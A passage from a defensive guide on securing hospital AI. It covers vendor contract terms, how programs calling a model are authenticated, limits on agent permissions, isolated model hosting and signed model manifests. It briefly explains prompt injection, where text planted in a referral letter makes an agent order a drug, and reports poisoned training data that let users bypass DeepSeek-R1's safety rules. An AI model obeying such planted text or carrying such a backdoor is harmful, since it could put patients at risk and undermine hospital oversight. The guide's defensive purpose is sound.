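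Some of the guide's sample terms could get in the way of the security work it recommends elsewhere. The licence clause says that the customer "shall not reverse engineer, decompile, or attempt to extract the AI model". Suppliers need protection against copying. But a proper security test may include trying to make a model reveal its prompt, its training data or enough outputs to copy it, and a tester who tries this could put the hospital in breach. Combined with the device contract's rule that the supplier picks the tester, the licence could leave the hospital with no right to test the model at all. An exception might read:

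> The hospital and testers it appoints may test the product's security, including its resistance to extraction. They will agree the scope with the supplier beforehand, stop once they have demonstrated a weakness, delete anything they extract, and not use it to build another product.

The note tool's supplier can't give permission on behalf of Company B, so the exception should require the supplier to get Company B's permission or provide a test copy that the hospital may attack.

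The confidentiality clause covers security assessments and performance benchmarks, and suggests five years of secrecy after the contract ends. The hospital may share them only with staff and contractors who need them, so it can't warn the supplier's other customers. This exception would allow a warning without publishing the attack itself:

> Either party may warn other customers, regulators and the health sector's information-sharing centre about a weakness, the versions it affects, its possible effects and ways to reduce the risk. The party giving the warning will tell the supplier first and allow 14 days for comment, but need not wait if attackers are using the weakness or patients are in danger. It will not reveal working attack instructions, source code or patient data.

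The 14 days are only a suggestion. The US already has such a centre, the Health Information Sharing and Analysis Center, which the council's director describes as the sector's main body for sharing threat information (Garcia, 2025, in *Securing the Future of Health Care*).

The right to delay updates causes a different problem. A hospital that spends six weeks validating a new stroke model may leave a known hole in the server open for all six. The guide does treat security patches separately, but it uses the figure of 72 hours in two ways: as the advance notice before a patch in one place and as the deadline for delivering an emergency patch in another. With the first reading, a hospital could wait three days for a fix that is ready now. A clearer rule would be:

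> The supplier will deliver security fixes separately from changes to the model wherever it can, and may install an urgent fix at once. The hospital may postpone an urgent fix only if it isolates the product or blocks the weakness in another way. If a fix has to change the model, the supplier will say so, keep the previous version and help the hospital test the new one within a week.

The rule matters most for the stroke model. A supplier that runs one hosted service for hundreds of hospitals can't leave a security hole open because one hospital objects. Going back to an old version can also bring back an old hole, so the hospital should treat rollback as temporary.

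### What can a hospital actually get?

Suppliers' standard terms differ greatly from these samples. In its *Addendum to MSA Ambient Scribe Services* (2026), PointClickCare, which sells software to care providers, disclaims all liability for customers' reliance on its AI features. The best figures on AI contracts come from TermScout, which rates technology contracts. Mack compares them with figures for ordinary online software contracts in *Navigating AI Vendor Contracts and the Future of Law*.

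| Term | AI contracts | Ordinary online software |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier caps its own liability | 88% | 81% |
| Contract caps the customer's liability | 38% | 44% |
| Supplier commits to obey all applicable laws | 17% | 36% |
| Supplier warrants that the product matches its documentation | 17% | 42% |
| Supplier claims data rights beyond what the service needs | 92% | 63% |

The sample isn't specific to healthcare, and Mack doesn't give its size. Hospital suppliers may do better on legal compliance, since HIPAA already binds them. But the fourth row shows that most of the suppliers in the sample don't promise that their documents are accurate, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to rely on an AIBOM or a security manual.

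The guide lists suppliers that won't sign the hospital's version of a business associate agreement among the main risks. If a supplier won't sign any version, the hospital can't lawfully send it patient data. Perhaps more often, a supplier insists on its own version. For example, clinicians who sign up online for Abridge, a note-drafting tool, accept the company's own agreement with the same click as its terms of use. That meets the requirement for an agreement, but the hospital should still check the supplier's version for the notice deadline, the training ban and the terms on outside AI companies.

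Large health systems can contest at least some of a supplier's terms. According to the consultancy Clearwater, lawyers who negotiate these contracts find that AI suppliers resist most on intellectual property, liability limits, indemnification and insurance. Encryption, test summaries and incident notice aren't on that list. This is mildly encouraging, because these terms do more for day-to-day security than an uncapped liability clause.

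Small hospitals often lack the staff to negotiate at all. Only 14% of healthcare organisations say that their IT security teams are fully staffed, a figure from the Health Sector Coordinating Council's *On the Edge* (2025), which concluded that risk from suppliers shouldn't be the care provider's responsibility alone. A small hospital will do best to ask for things that the supplier can produce once and give to every customer:

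- a yearly test summary;
- notice of incidents and model changes;
- a list of outside AI companies, with agreements in place;
- a ban on training with patient data;
- permission to test its own installation and warn others.

A hospital is unlikely to get a veto over changes to a hosted model. The next best term is a right to leave without penalty if a change makes the product unsafe. Where a supplier can't meet a term yet, the device contract suggests recording the current limitation, a date for fixing it and a review. Several of its clauses allow two years, which is reasonable for a scanner but too long for a note tool whose model may change several times in that period. Healthcare Innovation's *Cybersecurity Toolkit to Help Health Sector Manage Third-Party Services* describes another council toolkit, which helps customers anticipate incidents when they have too little leverage to change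 a supplier's security.

Buying together is more promising. Group purchasing organisations negotiate for many hospitals at once, and one of them, Premier, led the original device contract with Mayo Clinic and Siemens Healthineers (Health Sector Coordinating Council's *Health Industry Publishes Model Contract Language for Medical Technology Cybersecurity* (2022)). Suppliers write separate terms for big enough groups of buyers. Abridge's *Master Services Agreement*, for example, has a version for US government customers. In Canada, the national body Canada Health Infoway ran a competitive process to approve nine suppliers of AI note tools. Shared vetting can't settle everything, though, and *Regulating the drafting fiction* notes a warning in Saskatchewan's guidance that many Canadian contracts for these tools follow federal privacy law and not the province's own.

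Nobody seems to have published a count of which security terms hospitals win in negotiation. The first version of the device contract had about 1,500 downloads and drew 98 comments, which shows interest but not how often it was signed. A useful study would compare suppliers' and hospitals' template contracts with the contracts they signed. Legal Evolution's *What is market for limitation of vendor liability* (2022) did this for technology contracts in general, and treated its 289 negotiated agreements as the real measure of the market. A group purchaser probably already has enough signed contracts to do the same for hospital AI.

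## How should calls to a model be authenticated?

Multi-factor authentication protects people's accounts, but a program can't type in a code from a phone, so it needs its own credentials. The note tool has at least two: one for the EHR and one for Company B's language model. The stroke model's server mostly receives data, so its main authentication task is to check that incoming scans come from the hospital's image archive.

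### Both ends of the connection

Company B has to verify who is calling so that it can reject unauthorised callers and keep each customer's data separate. The note tool also has to verify that it has reached Company B before it sends a patient's conversation.

The note tool can use TLS (Transport Layer Security), the protocol that encrypts most internet traffic, to check that it has reached the right server. The server sends a certificate, in which an outside authority vouches that a particular public key belongs to a particular internet address. The server keeps the matching private key secret and uses it to sign part of the opening exchange. The note tool verifies that signature with the public key, so an impostor can't pass the check by copying the certificate. The note tool also checks that the certificate is in date, comes from an authority it trusts and names the address it meant to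 reach.

A common way to lose this protection is to switch off the certificate check. A developer whose test server has a self-signed certificate gets an error, disables the check to keep working, and forgets to restore it before release. The note tool still works normally and encrypts its connection, but it will now send the transcript, and possibly its credential, to anyone who can redirect its traffic. A tester can find this fault quickly by presenting a false certificate and checking whether the tool refuses to connect.

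A valid certificate shows whose server answered, but not which model is running on it.

### What a thief gains from each credential

There are more ways for a caller to prove its identity, and they differ most in what someone can do with a stolen copy.

A fixed API key is a long random string that the program sends with every request. Anyone who has the string can use it. Keys end up in source code, log files and emails between engineers, and they may stay valid for years because replacing one means updating every program that uses it.

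A program that authenticates with a shared secret sends it only to a token server, which returns an access token for the actual requests. A log of those requests therefore contains only tokens that soon expire. However, the program and the token server both need the secret, so a thief can steal it from either. *SMART on FHIR*, documentation from the health-data company Opala, restricts this method to trusted server-side environments. A phone app doesn't qualify, because anyone can take it apart and read a secret stored inside.

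Signed requests avoid the need for a shared secret. The program calling the model signs a short statement of its identity with a private key and exchanges the statement for a token. The token server needs only the public key, which a thief could not use to impersonate the program.

In mutual TLS, the caller has a certificate as well as the server. When they open a connection, each side proves that it holds the private key for its certificate. Each proof works for only one connection, so an eavesdropper can't reuse it.

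Most tokens are "bearer" tokens, which work for whoever presents them. A bound token works only if the caller also proves that it holds a particular private key. The token server can tie the token to the caller's mutual TLS certificate, or to a separate key that the caller uses to sign every request.

| Credential | What a thief can do with it |
|---|---|
| Fixed API key | Act as the hospital until someone cancels the key |
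| Shared secret | Get new tokens until someone replaces the secret |
| Bearer token, however obtained | Act as the hospital until the token expires |
| Signed request for a token | Very little, unless it reaches the token server before the original does |
| Recorded mutual TLS connection | Nothing |
| Bound token without its private key | Nothing |
| Private key | Act as the hospital until someone withdraws the key or certificate |

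The last row applies to all the stronger methods, so their security depends heavily on the machine that holds the private key. *Attackers Exploit Critical Flaw in MLflow* (Ahmed, 2026) reported in August that attackers were exploiting a flaw in MLflow, a popular platform for managing machine-learning models. The flaw lets people who haven't logged in reach internal services through the MLflow server and potentially collect credentials there. A supplier can keep its private key in a hardware security module, a device that signs with the key but never releases it. An intruder on the server could still have the device sign requests, but only until staff removed them from the server.

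The stronger methods also need maintenance. If a certificate used between the image archive and the AI server expires before anyone renews it, the stroke alerts stop. Mutual TLS still seems worth using there, because the hospital controls both machines and has few certificates to track. It should include their expiry dates in its routine system monitoring.

The hospital has less say over the supplier's connection to Company B. The supplier has to use whatever authentication method Company B offers, and many model APIs accept fixed keys. If that method is a fixed key, the supplier can at least use a separate key for each hospital, have Company B accept it only from the supplier's servers, and replace it on a schedule. If the supplier uses one key for all its customers, a leak exposes all of them, and replacing the key in a hurry could interrupt the service for everyone.

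### The exchange for the note tool, step by step

Programs can authenticate to the EHR with SMART Backend Services, a standard method that uses signed requests. It is for programs that use a FHIR API with no user logging in. FHIR is a common format and API for patient records, maintained by HL7, the organisation behind most standards for exchanging health data. HL7 describes the method mainly in *Backend Services* and *Client Authentication*, both part of version 2.2.0 of the SMART specification. EHR companies support the method, and Oracle's *Authorization Framework* lists it among the versions of SMART that Oracle Health implements.

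Suppose the note tool's server needs a patient's medication list.

1. **Register a public key.** The supplier creates a key pair, keeps the private key, and tells the hospital's authorisation server the web address where it publishes the public one. The hospital decides what data the tool may ever request, and the tool receives a client ID.
2. **Find the token server.** The tool downloads a small settings file from the EHR. It gives the token server's address and the signature algorithms that the server accepts.
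3. **Sign a statement.** The tool writes a JSON Web Token (JWT), a short structured message. It contains the client ID, the token server's address, an expiry time no more than five minutes ahead and an identifier that the tool has never used before. The tool signs the message with RS384 or ES384. The first is an RSA signature and the second an elliptic-curve signature, and both use the SHA-384 hash function.
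4. **Request a token.** The tool sends the signed statement over TLS 1.2 or later, along with the scopes it wants. A scope is a limited permission. For example, `system/MedicationRequest.rs` allows a program to read and search medication orders.
5. **Check the request.** The authorisation server finds the public key and verifies the signature. It rejects the statement if it has seen the identifier before, which stops a thief from replaying a copy. It also confirms that the hospital approved these scopes.
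6. **Issue the token.** The server returns an access token with its scope and lifetime. HL7 recommends a lifetime of 300 seconds and advises against anything longer.
7. **Call the API.** The tool attaches the token to its request for the medication list.
8. **Check the token.** The EHR confirms that the token is still valid and covers the requested data, then returns the list.

The tool needs permission to create a document so that it can file the finished draft. It should get a separate token for this, in line with HL7's advice to limit each token to the resources requested. Someone who steals the token used for reading then can't use it to write false statements into a chart.

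HL7 also advises against refresh tokens, which let a program renew its access without authenticating again. If the tool needs more time, it signs a new statement. Each new request gives the hospital a chance to refuse. Oracle's documentation cites this kind of frequent rechecking as a reason to use tokens.

The specification requires tokens to be short-lived but only recommends the 300-second limit, so an EHR that issues 15-minute tokens could still conform. The hospital should therefore check the token lifetime in its own server's responses. Even with a five-minute token, a thief sending 50 requests a second could send 15,000 before it expired. Limiting how many patients the tool may look up per minute would reduce the loss much more than shortening the token's lifetime.

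HL7 fixes the type of SMART tokens as "bearer", so a hospital that wants bound tokens needs something beyond the basic specification. HL7 also warns that a record may link to data on another organisation's server, and that a program that follows the link with its token attached gives that organisation the token.

The tool also needs to check the server's certificate. Otherwise, an impostor can take the signed statement, forward it to the real token server and collect the token. The address inside the statement doesn't prevent this, because it is the real server's address.

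### Replacing a stolen private key

If the private key leaks, the supplier replaces the matching public key on its web page. The hospital's server may still have a saved copy of the old public key, which HL7 allows it to keep for as long as the supplier's page specifies. If that is 24 hours, whoever has the leaked key can keep getting tokens for up to a day after the replacement. The hospital can cut off new tokens sooner by disabling the tool's client ID, and any remaining tokens then expire within minutes.

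HL7 strongly prefers that a supplier publish its public key at a web address rather than give the key directly to each hospital. Anyone who takes over that page can publish their own key and then log in as the note tool at every hospital that registered the address. But if each hospital stores the key itself, the supplier has to contact every customer to change it, and a hospital that misses the message will go on accepting a stolen key. HL7's preference is probably right for a supplier with hundreds of customers, provided the supplier guards the page as closely as its private key.

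### The SquareML key

In October 2026 it emerged that a leaked access key had put data on 238,000 members of Denver Health Medical Plan, a Colorado health insurer, at risk. The key belonged to the supplier SquareML and could have opened a database of personal and health information, according to *Vendor Key Leak Puts Data of 238,000 Denver Health Plan Members at Risk* (Arghire, 2026). This describes possible access rather than a known theft of the data.

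How such a key leaks determines which controls would have limited the damage. If an engineer leaves one in a code repository or a log file, a stranger may not find it for weeks, and a five-minute token would have expired by then. If requests are signed, the private key never has to appear in the code. A rule that the database accepts connections only from the supplier's own servers would also stop a stranger who finds the key, but not an intruder already on one of those servers.

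Giving each key access to less data helps against that intruder. A program that looks up one member at a time doesn't need a key to the whole database, but some programs do need everyone's data. HL7's examples include an analytics platform that imports records in bulk to study a population. For that kind of work, removing names and identity numbers before the supplier gets the data would probably protect patients more than any improvement to the credential.

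Complete access logs can show whether anyone used a leaked key, although they wouldn't prevent the leak. Without them, an organisation may have to warn everyone in the database about unauthorised access that might never have happened.

Another advantage of expiry is that it works even if nobody notices the theft. In one of this year's many account thefts, an intruder used the logins of Hartford HealthCare employees to enter Connecticut's Medicaid provider portal. According to the Connecticut Department of Social Services and Gainwell Technologies' *Notice of Data Security Incident*, the intrusion began on 4 March, three weeks before the state and its contractor found out, and exposed information on about 22,500 people.

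Suppliers can take even longer to tell customers about a breach. Attackers phished Xsolis, which sells AI for hospital billing and utilisation review, on 22 January and took files on 1.4 million people. Mayo Clinic, one of its customers, learned of it on 23 April, according to TechTarget's *Healthcare AI platform Xsolis suffers data breach impacting 1.4M individuals*. A hospital that waits for its supplier to say when to cancel a fixed key could leave the key working for those three months.

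### The right caller, the wrong patient

Suppose a fault in the note tool's scheduling code matches the 10:15 recording with the 10:30 patient. The tool requests the wrong chart with a valid token, and the EHR supplies it. Every check passes, but the authorisation is too broad because the token allows the tool to read any patient's medication list.

Backend Services makes this mistake easy because its usual scopes begin with `system/` and cover every patient the hospital has approved for that program. SMART App Launch, the method for apps that people open themselves, can tie a token to the patient whose chart the clinician has open. HL7 doesn't forbid patient-specific scopes in Backend Services, but the two sides must then agree separately on how to identify the patient. The clinician using the note tool is in the room during the visit, so a token from App Launch is the better choice for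 reading the chart. Backend Services suits work done with nobody logged in, such as a sepsis model that checks new laboratory results overnight.

If the supplier offers only Backend Services, the hospital can restrict the tool to patients who have an appointment that day with a clinician who uses it. This wouldn't catch the mix-up between the 10:15 and 10:30 patients, since both are on the list. The tool could catch it by showing the patient's name and date of birth beside the draft and requiring the clinician to confirm them before filing.

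New software often lacks rules about who may see which record. Cybernews' *Apps built on Lovable AI expose passport details and 200,000 chat messages* describes a scan of apps that people built by giving instructions to an AI coding platform. Of 34,545 apps that used a popular database service, 24,664 (71%) returned records to visitors who hadn't logged in. The researchers used only read requests and the key that each site gives to every browser. They blamed missing or unconfigured row-level security, the database rules that decide which rows each caller may see. These weren't hospital products, and a company that sells to hospitals should do far better. The figure is more worrying for small apps that a hospital's own staff might now build the same way.

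### Older interfaces

The stroke model receives scans through DICOM, the standard for storing and sending medical images, rather than FHIR. In basic DICOM, each machine identifies itself with a short name, and the receiver may check that the name is on its list. The name isn't secret and the sender doesn't have to prove it, so any machine on the network can claim to be the CT scanner. Many hospitals also send admissions, orders and laboratory results as HL7 version 2 messages, a much older format than FHIR. The usual protocol for sending these messages has no authentication of its own.

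DICOM can run over TLS with certificates on both sides, and so can the connections that carry the older messages, but hospital equipment can make this difficult to set up. A CT scanner may stay in service for over a decade, and its software may not support modern TLS, or only the manufacturer may be able to turn it on. The penetration test by Mirsky and colleagues also showed that hospital staff can believe their images are encrypted when they aren't.

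Where a scanner can't authenticate itself, the hospital can put a small gateway next to it. A short cable connects the scanner to the gateway, which uses mutual TLS to connect to the archive. This stops an intruder elsewhere on the network from altering images, but not someone with access to the short cable. A cheaper and weaker option is to put the scanners, archive and AI server on their own network segment, with a firewall that allows only the connections they need. This keeps out a hacked office computer, but every machine inside the segment still accepts unauthenticated connections from the others.

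### Agents with too many permissions

An agent may need to read charts, draft notes, queue orders and book appointments. The easiest way to set one up is to give it a single account that can do all of this for every patient. Developers do copy sample settings files, and the one in HL7's *Client Authentication*, though only an illustration, lists a single scope, `system/*.rs`, which covers reading and searching every type of record.

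Authentication can't stop an agent from following planted instructions. If text planted in a referral letter causes an agent to order a drug, the order still comes from the real agent with a valid token, so it passes the EHR's authentication check. The possible harm then depends on which actions the token permits.

Each agent should have its own identity, separate from the clinician's login and from other agents. The hospital can then switch off one agent without disrupting anything else, and can tell from the logs whether a person or a program placed an order. An agent should also never have more rights than the person it is working for. If a physiotherapist can't prescribe opioids, an agent acting for that physiotherapist shouldn't be able to either, even if the same agent may do so for a doctor.

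It also helps if the part of the agent that reads outside letters has no token that allows writing and passes on only a structured result, such as a list of medicines. A false entry could still get onto that list, but the letter couldn't directly trigger an order. If an order would change treatment, the EHR itself should hold it until a clinician signs it. A rule in the agent's prompt isn't enough, because planted text can override it.

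Suppliers can fairly object that requiring approvals and restricting permissions makes agents less useful. Clinicians who have to approve forty items a day will soon approve them without reading, and an agent that lacks one permission may fail halfway through a task. Hospitals should probably require a clinician's signature for orders but not for appointment reminders, which an agent can easily reverse.

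It is also hard to carry a user's identity from one organisation's system to another. Opala describes the Cross-Organization Data Access Profile, which lets a trusted outside system confirm the identity of a user who hasn't logged in to the receiving system, but Opala doesn't support it yet. Epic plans to admit outside agents in 2027. Before a hospital enables this, it should find out whether its logs will record the person behind each request or only the agent's company.

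### Keeping the model off the internet

A hospital can also reduce the number of people who can call the model. *Secure On-Premise Deployment of Open-Weights Large Language Models in Radiology* (Nowak, Laß and colleagues, April 2026) describes how University Hospital Bonn did this for a language model that helps radiologists with text. The hospital runs DeepSeek-R1, a model whose weights anyone can download, on one server in its own data centre. Patient data never goes to an outside model company, so the hospital doesn't need a key for such a company's API.

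The server's software runs in three network zones. The entry zone accepts connections only from the hospital's internal network. The chat program and the model run in a second zone that has no route to the outside. An optional third zone holds "airlocks", which are exits for particular purposes, such as checking logins against the hospital's staff directory. The server's firewall restricts each airlock to specified internal addresses. If a forbidden outward connection becomes possible, the system shuts the affected software down.

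This design limits the damage if an attacker gets in. Someone who exploited a flaw like the one in MLflow could take over a program in the middle zone, but would have no direct way to send patient data out. Nowak and colleagues point out that local hosting alone doesn't guarantee this protection, since the software depends on open-source components that may contain vulnerabilities or hidden malicious code.

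The team wrote automated tests that try forbidden connections and check the firewall rules, the minimum TLS version and the emergency shutdown. The system passed all of them. Twenty-two radiologists then used it for a week in July 2025, and the monitoring detected no outside connections. The automated tests are better evidence, because a week of use by so few people doesn't show how the system would withstand a skilled attacker. The tests can also run again after every update, when a firewall rule is most likely to break.

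Even an isolated system needs logins, because an intruder on the internal network can reach the entry zone as easily as the hospital's more than 10,000 employees can. Users log in through the staff directory, and only those who have completed a training course get access. Stored chats are also a new target inside the hospital, so the data protection officer limited their retention to 30 days.

The works council, which represents employees, agreed on condition that nobody collects usage statistics to monitor staff. Other hospitals may face the same conflict, because the logs used to detect a stolen account also show how each employee works. One compromise is to keep security logs but let only the security team open them, and only to investigate an incident.

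The Bonn server has eight data-centre graphics processors and needs staff to maintain it. The team's published software also has settings for smaller models that run on a single consumer graphics card, so staffing may be a bigger obstacle than hardware. A hospital with two IT workers is probably safer with a well-run hosted product than with a neglected server of its own. Isolating the stroke model takes much less work because it already runs locally and its server needs only a few connections inside the hospital. The supplier will want remote access for maintenance, which the hospital can open for each session and close afterwards.

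### Algorithms that may have to change

TLS certificates and signed requests are secure only as long as nobody can work out a private key from the public one. In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that each, while testing unreleased models, had found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies named no algorithms and are withholding their methods. They said the findings pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the US government's post-quantum standards, which are newer algorithms designed to resist quantum computers. Both companies plan to move their systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027.

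The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic speed up efforts to prevent cryptography attacks* reports that the US National Security Agency warned earlier that week of a "significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information. A group of large technology companies, including Apple, Google and Oracle, also called for faster adoption of the new algorithms.

A hospital can't tell from this whether the signatures in its own products are affected, but it needs to be able to replace an algorithm without replacing the product. The move to new algorithms had already begun. Willison (2026) quotes the cryptographer Matthew Green, who in July described a "historic transition" from RSA and elliptic curves to post-quantum algorithms. RS384 uses RSA and ES384 uses elliptic curves, so the note tool will eventually have to change its signatures whatever the companies found.

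A broken encryption algorithm does more lasting harm than a broken signature algorithm. If somebody could forge the note tool's signatures from the public key that the supplier publishes, they could request tokens as the note tool. The hospital could stop this by switching to another algorithm, and old recorded tokens would be useless because they had expired. But switching encryption algorithms doesn't protect traffic that has already been recorded. Someone who recorded the note tool's traffic this year could decrypt it in 2035 if the algorithm is broken by then, and a patient's account of abuse or an HIV diagnosis would still be sensitive. Hospitals should therefore ask about the encryption of patient data in transit before they ask about signatures.

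SMART allows a gradual change of signature algorithm. Servers and programs may support algorithms beyond RS384 and ES384, and each server's settings file lists the ones it accepts. The supplier can publish a new key alongside the old one, each with its own identifier. Once the hospital's server supports the new algorithm, the tool starts signing with the new key, and the supplier withdraws the old one.

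The last step is for the hospital's server to stop accepting the old algorithm. This is easy to postpone because everything works without it. But if the server still accepts the old signatures and the supplier hasn't withdrawn the old key, an attacker who can forge those signatures can still use them, even after the real tool has switched to the new algorithm.

The specification guarantees only the two current algorithms, so the supplier and the EHR company must both add the same new one before any of this can work. TLS certificates need a similar change on both sides. The hospital can ask both companies which algorithms their products use, whether changing them requires a new release or only new settings, and when they plan to make the change. A hospital that copies the HSCC guide's encryption clause into its contracts should add "or a stronger successor" after the named standards, so that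 the supplier can't cite the contract as a reason not to upgrade.

A hospital may have to change signature schemes more than once. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack from July that significantly weakened HAWK, a post-quantum signature scheme that no production system was using. People could check that attack easily by running the code, but *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) explains that subtler attacks can require human experts to verify them. A hospital may therefore have to decide whether to switch before the experts agree, which is much easier if switching is a routine that staff have practised.

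Old equipment will be the slowest to change. A scanner that can't run today's TLS won't get post-quantum algorithms either, but the gateway beside it can support them and is much cheaper to replace.

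## How can a hospital verify a model it runs itself?

Strong authentication keeps strangers off the stroke model's server, but it doesn't show whether the model is still the one the hospital tested. An administrator, an intruder with a stolen login or the supplier's own update program could have changed it. Unlike customers of a hosted product, the hospital holds the model's files and can check them.

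### What can change

A model's output depends on much more than its weights.

| Layer | Example of a change |
|---|---|
| Architecture | A new version has more layers |
| Weights | The supplier retrains the model on more scans |
| Numerical precision | Someone stores each weight in 4 bits instead of 16 to save memory |
| Input processing | The software rescales images differently before the model reads them |
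| Decision threshold | The cutoff for an alert moves from 0.5 to 0.95 |
| Prompt | The supplier rewords a language model's standing instructions |
| Reference documents | Someone replaces a drug guideline that the model looks up |
| Security settings | An update switches off logging or reopens an old account |

The stroke model has no prompt or reference documents, but a language model on the hospital's own server might have both.

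Changing the threshold alone can do a lot of damage. Suppose ten patients with a blocked artery arrive over a month, and the stroke model scores their scans 0.99, 0.97, 0.93, 0.90, 0.88, 0.81, 0.74, 0.66, 0.57 and 0.38. With the cutoff at 0.5, nine of the scans go to the top of the reading list and the stroke team gets a page for each. With the cutoff at 0.95, only two do. The weights file and the ten scores are the same in both cases, and so is any accuracy statistic based only on the scores. A hospital that checked only the weights would therefore miss the change.

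### Which changes are authorised?

A hospital authorises changes through change control, a procedure in which named people review, test and approve a change before it goes live. The Health Sector Coordinating Council recommends approval from both the product's business owner and the IT department. For the stroke model, the head of radiology and the IT manager might give these approvals.

A device manufacturer may also need the FDA's permission for a significant change. To avoid a new application each time, it can submit a predetermined change control plan with its original application, and the FDA then approves a set of future modifications in advance. The current guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a reissue of a document from December 2024. In the 2024 edition, the FDA recommends three parts:

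- **Description of modifications.** The manufacturer lists each planned change and the reason for it, how often updates will come, whether they install automatically, and whether every site gets the same version.
- **Modification protocol.** This covers how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it against criteria fixed in advance, and deliver the update. If a change fails those criteria and the manufacturer can't resolve the failure, it must not go out.
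- **Impact assessment.** The manufacturer weighs the benefits and risks of each change, and of all of them together.

One of the FDA's hypothetical examples, similar to the stroke model, is software that checks chest X-rays for misplaced feeding tubes and moves suspicious images up the radiologist's queue. Its plan allows the manufacturer to retrain the model to reach a stated higher sensitivity and to support more X-ray machines. The manufacturer then uses the same images to train the model to find collapsed lungs as well, with equal accuracy. That change isn't in the plan, so it needs a new application.

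A planned change can also fall outside the plan if the manufacturer departs from the agreed method. In another of the FDA's examples, a manufacturer retrains ventilator software as planned but has to judge the results against a different reference standard from the one in the protocol, so it must apply again.

The manufacturer of Fibresolve, a product that helps diagnose a scarring disease of the lungs, used one of these plans to update its model. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, the new version had to meet the original's targets for sensitivity and specificity on test patients whose data had not been used in the retraining. It also had to perform no worse than the old version in subgroups of patients.

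The plans are optional, as the FDA explained to manufacturers in a webinar, *Final Guidance* (2025). In the EU, an update may trigger a new conformity assessment, so manufacturers often leave a model unchanged after launch, even as its accuracy falls. A proposed reform of EU device law would introduce similar plans, but only for changes that the manufacturer can foresee when it applies (*The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*). More countries may follow, because an international forum of device regulators finalised principles for such plans in August (Al-Faruque, 2026, *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*).

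FDA approval of a plan doesn't mean the hospital has approved the update. The agency will consider plans that include automatic updates, and its guidance mentions only as example questions whether users can opt out and whether the manufacturer has a rollback plan. A retrained stroke model could therefore be installed overnight under an FDA-approved plan and still be an unauthorised model change. The hospital should ask for a copy of the plan before purchase and switch off automatic installation if the product allows it.

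### Hashes and signed manifests

The simplest check is to compute each file's hash, which changes if the file does, and compare it with the one recorded when the hospital approved the model. But if the recorded hashes are stored on the same server as the model, an intruder can alter a file and then replace its recorded hash.

A digital signature prevents this. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard model-signing format of the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body. The supplier makes a manifest, which lists all the model's files with the hash of each, and signs it with a private key. The signature goes in a separate file, so the supplier doesn't have to repackage the model. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature.

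The manifest has to cover the template and settings files as well as the weights. In *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*, Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026) changed the output of fifteen deployed models by altering only those files.

Suppose the stroke model has four files, and somebody has raised the cutoff in the settings file to 0.95. The hashes here are invented and shortened.

| File | Hash in the manifest | Hash on the server | Match? |
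|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 7c1e… | 7c1e… | Yes |
| Architecture | 04bd… | 04bd… | Yes |
| Image rescaling code | e95a… | e95a… | Yes |
| Settings | 3f82… | b6d0… | No |

The checking program works in this order:

1. It verifies the signature on the manifest. This passes, because nobody has touched the manifest.
2. It confirms that the signer is one the hospital trusts.
3. It computes the hash of every file on the server and compares it with the manifest.
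4. It finds that the settings file doesn't match and refuses to load the model.

*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), guidance from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), says a model's signature is valid only if every component matches. If one file has changed, the whole model fails the check, even if the others are intact. The program that runs the check should also reject any file that isn't in the manifest.

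If the intruder changes the hash in the manifest to b6d0, the first step fails. If the intruder then signs the altered manifest with another key, the second step fails, provided the hospital has specified whose signature it accepts. A program that accepts any valid signature offers almost no protection.

The supplier's manifest can't cover a cutoff that the hospital chooses, so the hospital needs a second manifest for its local settings, signed with its own key. The hospital should keep that key on a different machine, and the person who edits the settings shouldn't be able to sign the manifest alone. If the product stores its cutoff in a database, the checking program has to export the value to a file before hashing it.

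The hospital's manifest can also include reference documents, but staff must then sign a new manifest each time they revise a document. This is manageable for a drug formulary updated monthly but would be impractical for a folder that clinicians edit every day.

### When to check

CoSAI recommends checking the model immediately after download and again just before the software loads it into memory. A check at installation alone would miss any later changes.

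Checking at each load also misses later changes, because a server may run for months without reloading its model. During that time, an intruder could change the cutoff in the settings file, and the program might reread the file without triggering a check. An hourly or nightly check would catch this. The check takes about a second for the stroke model, whose files might total a few hundred megabytes. At one gigabyte per second, a 700-gigabyte language model takes nearly 12 minutes, a long delay if the server has to restart during a busy clinic. To shorten the check, CoSAI suggests hashing files, or portions of very large files, in parallel. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) proposes running the checks on graphics processors.

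The hospital also has to decide in advance what happens when a check fails overnight. Refusing to load the model stops the stroke alerts, which is what some attackers want. It is probably better to load a stored copy of the approved version automatically and call a staff member.

An intruder who controls the server's operating system can defeat all these checks by altering the checking program so that it always reports success. Running the check from another machine helps a little, but the compromised server can still send that machine clean copies of the files while it runs different ones.

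Hardware attestation deals with this problem. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) describes it as hardware that signs a statement of which program ran on which inputs. In a typical design, the processor hashes each piece of software as it starts. A separate machine sends the processor a random number, and the processor returns the hashes and that number, signed with a key built into the chip. The random number prevents an intruder from replaying an old answer. The separate machine compares the hashes with the approved ones.

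Attestation still requires the hospital to trust the chip's manufacturer and the supplier to provide the expected hashes for each release. It usually covers what the server loaded, so it can miss a later attack on the running program. If the model runs on a graphics processor, that processor needs attestation as well. There seems to be little published experience of attestation in clinical AI. A hospital will benefit more from starting with signed manifests and tight control of administrator accounts.

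### What a valid signature can't show

A signature vouches for the files' origin and integrity, but CoSAI says explicitly that it doesn't guarantee the model's performance, fairness or robustness.

If someone poisons a model before it is signed, it still passes every check. Poisoned training data leaves "no obvious fingerprints in the final system" (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026, *AI Integrity*). Banerjee and Aarne report that in 2025 a security researcher planted text in public code repositories that were used to train DeepSeek-R1, the model that University Hospital Bonn runs, and that this let users bypass the model's safety rules. Bypassed safety rules matter fairly little in a radiology department, but DeepSeek's signature would have been just as valid if the planted text had taught the model to overlook a drug interaction.

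An insider at the supplier could also replace the weights between training and release. Signing immediately after training leaves less time for this, so CoSAI recommends signing both then and at publication.

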